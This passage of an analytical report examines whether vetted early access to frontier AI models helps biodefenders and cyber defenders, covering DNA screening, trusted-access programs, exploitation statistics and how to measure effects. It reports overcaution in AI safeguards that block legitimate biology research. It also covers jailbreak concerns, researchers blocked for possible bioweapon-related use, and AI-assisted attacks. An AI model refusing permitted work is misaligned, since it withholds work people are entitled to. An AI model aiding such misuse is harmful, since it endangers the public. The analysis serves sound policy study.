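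Before a protein that attaches to a virus can be used as a treatment, researchers have to show that it stops infection in cells and animals, and then that it is safe and effective in people. After that, regulators have to approve it, a manufacturer has to produce it in quantity and clinics have to deliver it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from finding a biological target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. A six-month head start is 3 to 5% of that. By April 2026, no drug that AI had fully discovered or designed had passed phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

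Emergencies can greatly shorten vaccine development. Moderna finalized the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine that December. A better AI model could have saved only a few days of design work, because testing and production took nearly all the time.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time needed to develop a new vaccine to 100 days. If it succeeds, a six-month head start would be long enough to develop a vaccine against a known threat, though probably not to vaccinate a whole country. But vaccine developers usually need to know which pathogen to target, whereas software defenders can search for flaws before anyone attacks. Much of what biodefenders can do early is therefore general preparation, such as designing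 vaccines for virus families that are likely to cause outbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledges that AI can't remove many of these delays. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes many obstacles to faster drug development more to policy and operations than to scientific capability. The company has set up a physical biology lab for its own drug program, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

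Attackers also need laboratories and sensitive materials, but these barriers are not absolute, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). An attacker who gets past them can skip the safety trials and regulatory approval that take up much of a defender's time. In the four-fraction model of a head start, AI speeds up the discovery of a biological fix but does much less to increase the share of people who receive it.

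### A patch for DNA screening

The clearest example of biodefenders fixing a weakness before the public learned of it involved the software many DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The software compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags close matches, such as an order resembling a toxin gene, for a person to review. AI tools for designing proteins could undermine this check, because a redesigned protein may look unfamiliar and still work.

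Wittmann and colleagues (2025) measured the risk in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft researchers. They chose 72 proteins of concern, used freely available design software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions, and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening tools. They did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins.

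The tools recognized the natural proteins well but did not reliably catch the redesigned ones, and some tools missed far more than others. The researchers privately told screening providers about the problem and worked with them on fixes before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025. After the updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work like the originals.

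The share of dangerous orders that would get through may differ from the remaining 3%, because computer predictions of whether a protein works are often wrong. Some of the versions that the tools missed would be harmless, and others that seemed unlikely to work might be dangerous. The fix also works only at suppliers that screen orders and have installed the update. Screening that relies on resemblance to known proteins may become less effective as design tools produce proteins less like any found in nature. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of OpenAI's partners, is working on screening that tries to predict what a sequence would do.

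The researchers also limited access to their data, publishing overall results but withholding details that could help someone evade screening. Scientists who need those details apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who they are and why they want the data. The checks are stricter for more hazardous data. Theori, by contrast, made its Copy Fail exploit public.

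Screening providers' head start came from learning about the weakness first, not from having a better model, since anyone, including attackers, could download the design tools. The study is good evidence that warning providers privately can improve a biological safeguard. It can't show whether the fix prevented an attack, because there is no sign that anyone was exploiting the weakness.

### OpenAI's biology programs

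In June 2025 OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for biology but was still working out the rules. It expected its next models to reach the High level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, at which a model could give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. It therefore trained its models to give the public general explanations of subjects such as virology but withhold detailed laboratory instructions. It also planned a biodefense summit for that July.

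The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed OpenAI's approach. But its *Risky Business* asked how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks and what balance the trusted access program would strike.

OpenAI has since created several ways to get access, including the Life Science Research Special Access Program for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. The models these institutions use may answer dual-use questions in more detail but still block anything associated with making weapons. OpenAI says it considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls. It also admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

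A separate program covers ordinary biology research with OpenAI's general-purpose models. To join, an organization has to prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and biosecurity.

GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences, is the most specialized option. OpenAI offered it to qualified US companies in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. It outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. For another test, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences and, for comparison, 57 earlier scores by human experts. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at generating new sequences. Counting only the best attempt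 overstates the model's performance relative to the experts unless they also had ten tries.

These tests suggest that GPT-Rosalind can help with research, but none measured whether biodefenders could detect or stop an outbreak sooner. OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense for that purpose on May 29, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). OpenAI pays for access for developers of defensive tools, and qualified groups anywhere can apply. It also gives access to selected US government agencies and allied partners with approved health or biodefense missions.

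Many partners were just starting when OpenAI announced the program. Fourth Eon said it was "excited to test" the model. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to add GPT-Rosalind to its protein-engineering system, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was studying how AI could help its scientists choose better treatment candidates. OpenAI was also extending access to CEPI, which was working to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak then under way. The announcement reports no results from any of these groups, so it does not show that their defenses had improved.

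A week later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a broader plan to help societies detect threats sooner and develop treatments faster. It argues for equipping responsible defenders now, while work continues on safeguards, evidence and governance.

### Anthropic's biology programs

Anthropic began with individual exemptions. It put classifiers on its more capable models to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but lets some users work without the classifiers. Its staff check by hand that each user's organization is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* tells researchers with a legitimate need to ask the support team about an exemption.

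Anthropic was much stricter with Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. The company's tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere.

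In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. This mostly helped patients, students and doctors asking everyday questions. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design, the subjects a vaccine developer is most likely to need.

The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in late August that the first participants had enrolled, in partnership with the US government. They can use Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research, while safeguards in other fields remain. In September only US organizations had access, but Anthropic planned to include more scientists and foreign partners. The program also covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

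Anthropic therefore gave life scientists access later than software defenders. Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview in April, more than four months before Anthropic announced the first participants in the biology program. In the meantime, most biologists had to use weaker models than those available to programmers. That may have been right given the danger, but it gave biodefenders no head start over Anthropic's other customers.

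| Program | Who can get access | What it unlocks | Oversight | Status and published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Checks on biosafety, security and intended use; monitoring | By request; no results |
| OpenAI access for biology research | Vetted organizations | General-purpose models for approved biology work | A named person watches for insider threats; misuse reported within 24 hours | Taking applications; no results |
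| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations worldwide | A specialized life-science model | Safety review; access limited to approved users | In use; research benchmarks |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools; selected government partners | Sponsored or expanded access to GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI reviews applicants and missions | First partners named; no biodefense results |
| Anthropic exemptions | Users vetted by hand | Models without the biological classifiers | Checks on legitimacy, policy compliance and security | In use; no results |
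| Anthropic life sciences program | Life-science professionals, starting with US organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Vetting; US government involved in enrollment | First participants enrolled; no results |

None of these programs controls the specialized tools that many biologists use. University groups publish protein-design software that anyone can download, including the kind that Wittmann and colleagues tested. NTI has worked on managed access for such tools, in which developers would check users before giving them the riskier tools. NTI doesn't release the tools itself, so it can only recommend these checks. Managed access would also do little about versions that people have already downloaded.

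### How vetting differs from cybersecurity

Access programs for biology rely more on institutions than the cybersecurity programs, which accept individuals into their lower tiers. Most serious work on dangerous pathogens takes place in organizations with laboratories, safety officers and managers, so a developer can ask the organization to vouch for its researchers and monitor them after they get access.

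OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organizations to have ways to report misconduct, including anonymously, and to run background checks where appropriate. They must regularly review who has access, divide sensitive duties among several people, and name someone to watch for insider threats. They must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or a stolen account. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it judges this necessary.

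These rules leave much of the work to the institution, which knows its own staff better than OpenAI does. A large drug company probably has most of the controls already, but a small public health laboratory in a poor country may not, even though it could be the first to see a new disease. That laboratory may benefit more from having a larger partner run the model and share the findings.

Biodefense also has far fewer defenders than software, because few organizations design vaccines or screen DNA orders. A developer can therefore spend longer on each applicant. A small community is easier to warn privately, as the DNA screening study showed.

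It is much harder to learn whether vetting works in biodefense than in cybersecurity. Attackers probe public websites constantly, so a security team can see within hours whether a new defense is stopping them. Deliberate biological attacks are rare, so a year without one would probably have happened without the vetting too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a count of biological harms that its access program prevented. They could publish intermediate results, such as how many additional dangerous test orders a partner's screening tool now catches, but neither has.

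Anthropic has its own drug program, so some applicants for access may be its competitors. This adds to the concern about private companies deciding who gets access. The US government's involvement may reduce the risk of unfair decisions, and published admission rules, like those Anthropic has for security professionals, would reduce it further.

### The risk from a vetted insider

The main objection to these programs is that one approved scientist could cause harm that nobody can undo. A software company can block a stolen account and patch the flaw that a thief found with it, but nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread. Trusted laboratories faced this risk before AI. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although the scientist died before any trial.

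Vetting may not identify such a person, because harmful and beneficial research can look the same. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A hostile government could also exploit this ambiguity by applying through a real institute with well-qualified staff. According to the US intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites, several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

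In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that Anthropic does not know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. The case shows that scientific expertise alone does not establish that someone can be trusted, and that a developer may have to act without knowing what a user intends.

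The case for access is that blocking defenders hinders their work. A model that won't discuss virology can't help design a vaccine, and attackers may later get an equally capable model from a developer with weaker safeguards. An insider at a virus laboratory also has dangerous materials and the skill to use them, so the model may add less to their capabilities than to a novice's. But Anthropic found that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so it might help even a specialist considerably.

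The risk depends heavily on the number of approved users. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting serious misuse in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one user does so is then about 0.05% a year with 50 users and nearly 5% with 5,000. A cybersecurity program could accept the higher risk because most of the damage would be limited and repairable. For a capability that could help start a pandemic, 5% a year would be far too high unless other safeguards stopped nearly every attempt.

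Developers can reduce the danger by unlocking only the capabilities each defender's work requires. A company that screens DNA orders needs help judging suspicious sequences but no help growing viruses. An agency that forecasts outbreaks may need little help with dangerous biology. These groups could get broad access soon at fairly low risk, and they are also the most able to use a head start of a few months.

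Vaccine developers are a harder case because some of their work requires the same knowledge as an attack. An AI company could approve their projects one at a time, require two people to authorize the riskiest requests, and keep records for someone outside the team to review. It could also run the model itself and send back finished designs, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 in Claude Security. These controls would slow researchers somewhat, but the trials and manufacturing that follow usually take far longer.

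## Measuring whether the balance has shifted

A head start shifts the offense-defense balance only if attackers succeed less often, or do less damage, than they would have without it. AI developers have published much more about the flaws their early-access programs find than about the attacks those programs prevent.

### Four kinds of measure

| Measure | What it counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
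| Activity | Work that defenders do | Flaws found and reported |
| Output | Protection that reaches users | Patches installed |
| Outcome | What attackers achieve | Flaws exploited, systems broken into, money and records lost |
| Effect | The outcome compared with what would have happened without the head start | Fewer break-ins than in similar software whose makers had no early access |

Anthropic's counts of findings measure activity. Its counts of patches fall just short of measuring output, because they leave out installation.

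Defenders can do a lot of work and patch many flaws without reducing the number that attackers use. Suppose a product has 400 flaws that attackers could use, and attackers have enough skilled people to use 10 of them each quarter. If defenders patch 300 and every user installs the patches, attackers can still use 10 of the remaining 100. But if the product had only 12 such flaws and defenders patched 9, attackers could use at most 3. It's impossible to tell from the number of patches alone which case applies.

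A better outcome doesn't show that a head start had an effect either, since attacks might fall because the police arrested a ransomware gang. An unchanged outcome is just as hard to interpret. In an interview with Bressers (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck suggested that the number of exploited flaws may hold steady because only so many people carry out attacks. In that case, the number would have held steady even without a head start.

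### How many flaws attackers exploited in 2026

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (Garrity, 2026) is the most detailed record for the first half of the year. VulnCheck counts a flaw as exploited once there is public evidence of an attack, such as a notice from the software's maker or an attack on a decoy computer. It added 495 flaws to its list between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of flaws published in the CVE catalog grew by 45% over the same period. New exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of new catalog entries, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

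The catalog then grew even faster. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, while the tracking site CVE.ICU listed 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The share of flaws exploited was still about 1.4%.

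The number of flaws that attackers exploit can rise sharply even if the share they exploit stays flat. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 50,000 flaws, they use 700. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, they use 1,400. The absolute count did rise in 2026. VulnCheck's list gained 1,363 flaws by November 13, compared with 884 in all of 2025, which is about 78% more per day.

Most of the increase came after June. VulnCheck added 2.7 flaws a day in the first half of the year and 6.4 a day from July to mid-November. The public had Fable 5 for only three days before July, so the timing is consistent with models of this class helping attackers, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been available since April.

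But some of the increase may come from changes in record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges VulnCheck's list with three others, shows only 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, VulnCheck must have added more than nine flaws a day after August, over three times its rate in the spring. The date on a listing is when somebody recorded the attack, not when it began, so VulnCheck may have found more evidence of older attacks.

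The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter list of exploited flaws. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* points out that CISA is conservative about what it adds and that the list mostly reflects what US federal agencies can see. The list's growth also accelerated during 2026, from 13% around the middle of the year (Cisco Talos, *Don't swing at everything*) to 37% by October (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions up to November 27, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025.

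Google counts only flaws that became public and came under attack within the same period. It found 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Its average for zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

| Who counted | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
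|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, all exploited flaws | 884 | 1,363 by November 13 | 78% per day |
| KBY Technologies, from CISA's list | 224 | 324 by November 27 | 45% |
| Google, flaws published and exploited in the same period | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 67% per month |
| Google, zero-days | 8 a month | 11 a month to the end of August | 38% per month |

All four counts rose, but more slowly than the number of published flaws. That number depends partly on who is allowed to catalog flaws, so the slower rise doesn't show that defenders are winning. The CVE program has let more organizations issue catalog numbers, which is a large part of why Zero Day Clock never divides exploited flaws by published ones. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of these organizations have been clearing backlogs. Lists of exploited flaws can grow for similar reasons. Garrity links much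 of their growth since 2024 to security firms that began cataloging flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a tool for building websites.

The number of published flaws is also a poor measure of danger. According to Hinton, attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws covered in Microsoft's September 2026 release and one of the 1,415 covered in its October release. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, likewise found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Fixing a few of those during a head start could matter more than fixing thousands of others.

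### Why totals can't reveal Glasswing's effect

Project Glasswing is too small to show up in these totals. The 442 catalog entries that credit Anthropic are about 0.5% of the year's total, according to Cornelißen. If attackers exploited those flaws at the usual rate of 1.4%, they would use about six. Even if Glasswing had kept attackers from using all six, the difference would be too small to notice in a list of 1,363. Glasswing's partners also fixed many flaws privately in their own products, but there is no public estimate of how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited.

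Researchers can also check whether attackers exploit the flaws that AI finds. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck compared 1,061 AI-discovered flaws with its list of exploited flaws and found 14 matches, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that AI-discovered flaws are no more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 flaws that he could trace to Anthropic. The usual rate would have produced about two, so this result is no evidence either way about Glasswing.

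These comparisons include only published flaws that defenders reported. They leave out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, even though a head start is meant to prevent attacks that use such flaws.

### How quickly attacks follow publication

The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. The table shows VulnCheck's breakdown of the exploited flaws, with the 2025 figures halved for comparison with the first half of 2026.

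| When evidence of an attack appeared | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days later | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days later | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year later | 160 | 148 |

Attacks in the month after publication nearly doubled, while attacks on or before publication day fell slightly. This would be expected if attackers were using AI mainly to build exploits from patches and public notices, but better detection could also explain some of it. Garrity told Bressers that either explanation was possible, but that attackers were "probably moving faster".

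Google's figures suggest the same thing. Woollacott reports an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. If those figures include Google's zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploited only after they were public rose from 2.5 to 7 a month, accounting for 60% of the total increase. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers may have found AI more useful for comparing patches and product versions than for discovering zero-days.

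This is a problem for defender-first programs, which look mainly for unknown flaws, because each flaw they fix gives attackers another patch to study. But zero-days still matter a great deal for some crimes, such as ransomware. VulnCheck (2026) reports that defenders first learned of 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 because attackers were already using them. Finding those flaws first would have given defenders warning.

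Other published figures make attackers look much faster. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, only 39% of the exploited flaws had evidence of an attack within 31 days. A gap this large suggests that the two firms count different things, though attackers may have sped up over the summer. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, measures from when somebody publishes a demonstration exploit, and found that 88% of attacks using one began within 48 hours, according to Cornelißen. That figure leaves out the time before the demonstration appeared, as well as flaws that never had one.

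A recent case shows how quickly attackers can exploit newly published flaws. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, free software for patients' medical records. More than 100 flaws in it became public in November 2026, many of them published by VulnCheck. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the first batch's publication. Over the next 23 days, VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. Attackers stole the decoys' database passwords and installed backdoors.

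None of the OpenEMR flaws was on CISA's list in early December, so anyone relying on that list would have missed the attacks. The decoys don't measure how many real clinics attackers broke into. Still, the case illustrates the danger of publishing flaws faster than small organizations can install patches.

### Attacks made with AI

Most evidence of AI-assisted attacks comes from individual cases. The clearest case before Fable 5's release came in May 2026, when Google identified the first zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, a criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google stopped the attack before it began. The article also reports that state-backed hackers from China, North Korea and Russia were using AI to research vulnerabilities.

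Cases like this were not yet typical. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks threats, found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of 2026, but that most improved existing methods and still relied on human direction.

Google saw a change by September. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from prompting AI to having it act autonomously. Three weeks later, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, not to an attacker.

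These reports suggest that attackers used AI more after strong models became public, but they don't give comparable rates of AI use from before and after the releases. A victim often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. Google sees more than most because it can see how people misuse its own models, but it sees much less of what attackers do with models they run on their own computers.

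Counting published exploits wouldn't reliably show whether the balance between offense and defense has shifted. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws cataloged in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before. Much of the growth came from AI-written code, some of which was misleading or didn't work.

### What experts expect

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation with experts, predicts that attackers will benefit more in the near term. AI speeds up much of an attacker's work, including scouting a target, finding flaws and deceiving people. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and these tasks are harder to speed up. Anthropic's backlog of unreported and unpatched flaws fits this argument well.

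The consultation's long-term outlook is more hopeful, with AI potentially shifting the balance toward defenders if they keep investing and coordinating. It forecasts that controlled access will slow the spread of offensive capabilities only temporarily. It also warns that there are no widely accepted ways to evaluate these capabilities or track how they change, and compares this to the early internet, when companies could easily demonstrate what a new technology did but struggled to measure its security. The consultation makes no formal findings or recommendations, so it is best read as an informed forecast.

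CNAS warned in September 2025 that attackers can concentrate their computing budgets on one promising target. If CNAS is right, the damage may come from a few expensive attacks on important targets, which would barely show up in a count of exploited flaws.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, also from 2025, lists 44 possible effects of AI on cyber conflict, some favoring attackers and others favoring defenders. Code could therefore become more secure while fraud becomes more convincing, so better defense against one kind of attack wouldn't show that the overall balance had shifted toward defenders.

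VulnCheck is the most optimistic about access programs. It thinks the danger from frontier models has been exaggerated and that, for now, giving defenders these models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But its data end in June, when the strongest models had barely reached the public, and its own list of exploited flaws has since grown much faster.

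### A test using Glasswing's admission dates

Estimating the effect of a head start requires a comparison group. Anthropic admitted organizations in stages during 2026, so for several months some defenders had access while others waited for it. Researchers could treat each product as one case and count how many of its flaws attackers exploited each quarter.

| Makers admitted in | April to June | July to September | October to December |
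|---|---|---|---|
| April | Access | Access | Access |
| June | Mostly waiting | Access | Access |
| October | Waiting | Waiting | Access |

Researchers should compare each newly admitted group's products only with products whose makers are still waiting for access. The April group's products are a poor comparison for the June group's, because the number of flaws in them may still be falling as users install patches. The October group includes security testers who don't make software, so researchers also need to separate them from the software makers.

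The calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose exploited flaws per quarter fall from 10 to 7 in the admitted group and from 10 to 9 in a similar group that is still waiting:

effect = (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2

Researchers use the waiting group's decline to estimate what would have happened to the admitted group without access. By that estimate, attackers would have exploited 9 flaws in the admitted products instead of 7, so the estimated effect is two fewer exploited flaws per quarter. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can partly check that assumption by seeing whether the two groups' counts rose and fell together in 2024 and 2025.

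With counts this small, the result could easily be chance. If attackers exploit each flaw independently of the others, random variation would typically move the estimate by about 6 in either direction, three times the size of the effect. Researchers would need about 35 times as much data to tell an effect of this relative size from chance, or roughly 350 exploited flaws per group in the first quarter. VulnCheck recorded only about 250 a quarter across all software in the first half of 2026. A real study would therefore have to combine data from many quarters, unless the effect were much larger.

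A more direct experiment would need less data. Researchers could give equally skilled teams the same model and budget, and ask some to attack a product's March version and others its October version. If the October teams took much longer to find a usable flaw, the balance for that product would have shifted toward defense. The teams would have to avoid looking up flaws that had since become public. The experiment would also have to allow for other improvements made between March and October, and it couldn't show whether users had installed the October version.

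### What could make the estimate wrong

Each row below changes one thing about the example. In the first row, the estimate is correct.

| Situation | Admitted group | Waiting group | Estimate | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | 10 to 7 | 10 to 9 | −2 | Access prevented two |
| Admitted products were improving faster anyway | 10 to 7 | 10 to 9 | −2 | Access prevented none |
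| Attackers switched targets | 10 to 7 | 10 to 11 | −4 | Two moved and the total didn't change |
| The waiting group used public models | 10 to 7 | 10 to 7 | 0 | AI prevented two in each group |
| The admitted group got better at noticing attacks | 10 to 9 recorded | 10 to 9 recorded | 0 | Access prevented some, but better detection hid the decline |

Selective admission is the most obvious problem, because many of the organizations Anthropic chose had large security teams that were improving their products anyway. They may also have benefited more from other changes. On June 10, for example, CISA ordered US federal agencies, which use a lot of software from Glasswing's partners, to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

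Matching products by age, size, staffing and past attacks would help, but a lottery would be better. When a program has more qualified applicants than places, it can admit them in random order without reducing the number it admits. Anthropic could do this most easily with its free scans of open-source projects, since it already has to decide which project to scan next.

Displacement, in which attackers switch to less protected targets, makes a program look better than it is. In the table's third row, access prevents two attacks on admitted products, but attackers exploit two more flaws in the waiting group instead. The estimate doubles even though the total number of exploited flaws stays the same.

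There is some reason to expect displacement. Garrity told Bressers that around 2021 attackers shifted from stealing passwords to exploiting flaws, probably because more organizations had begun asking users for a second proof of identity. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it is a reason for studies to also track break-ins that don't involve a software flaw. Website-building tools accounted for a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, a larger share than usual. The increase could reflect displacement from better-protected software or more thorough reporting by the firms that monitor WordPress.

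Public models make the effect look smaller than it is. The April group had only about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, less than the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. Glasswing's partners had also searched open-source code that many other companies use, so products in the waiting group received some of the same fixes. From July onward, the test would mostly measure the value of getting AI earlier or with fewer blocks, rather than the value of having it at all.

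Undetected attacks can bias the result either way. Suppose attackers exploited 20 flaws in the admitted group before the program and 14 afterward. If defenders noticed 50% of the first set and 64% of the second, they would record a fall from 10 to 9, and a 30% drop would look like a 10% drop. Early access to AI could easily raise the detection rate in this way, because the same models help defenders investigate attacks.

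Official lists would not correct for uneven detection. Of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its decoys in the first half of 2026, only 12 had reached CISA's list. Running identical decoys for both groups would keep detection more even. Researchers would also have to wait, because attackers may not use some of the flaws from 2026 until 2027 or later. Thirty percent of the flaws that joined VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year.

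### What programs would have to publish

Nobody outside the programs can run this test with the information now available. Anthropic's public ledger is not reliable enough. In September, Garrity found that one part of it listed 70 CVE entries and another listed 82. Anthropic had also updated it only twice, in bulk, so its disclosure dates were misleading.

A useful release would include:

- the date each organization received access, the date it began using the model, and the products it searched
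- the applicants that were rejected or had to wait, with the reasons
- the dates on which somebody found, reported and patched each flaw, including flaws that companies fixed quietly in their own products
- the share of users who had installed each patch after 7, 30 and 90 days
- every known attack on the admitted products, with the flaw or other method the attacker used and an estimate of the losses
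- any misuse of the program itself, such as stolen accounts

Some of this information would help attackers, especially the details of unpatched flaws. AI companies could give the full records to an independent research group and publish only totals for each group of products. Software makers would have to supply the installation figures, because the AI companies don't have them. The researchers should announce their method before seeing the results, because there are many ways to define an exploited flaw, and a program's supporters or critics could pick the definition that suited them.

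No single result would settle the matter, but the timing of a decline would be especially informative. If the decline began when users installed the patches, and appeared in each group after that group was admitted, it would be hard to explain by anything other than the head start.

| What to check | Result that would support a shift toward defense | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
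| Attacks on admitted products | They fall compared with waiting products, after users install the patches | They fall equally in both groups, or the decline begins before admission |
| Attacks on all software | They fall, or rise less than past trends would predict | Attacks on other targets rise by as much as the program prevented |
| Attacks on newly patched flaws | They stay about the same | They rise enough to cancel out a decline in zero-days |
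| Effort needed to find a usable flaw | Test teams need more time and money than before | Test teams succeed as quickly as before |
| What happens once attackers have an equal model | Admitted products stay harder to attack | The advantage disappears within a few months |
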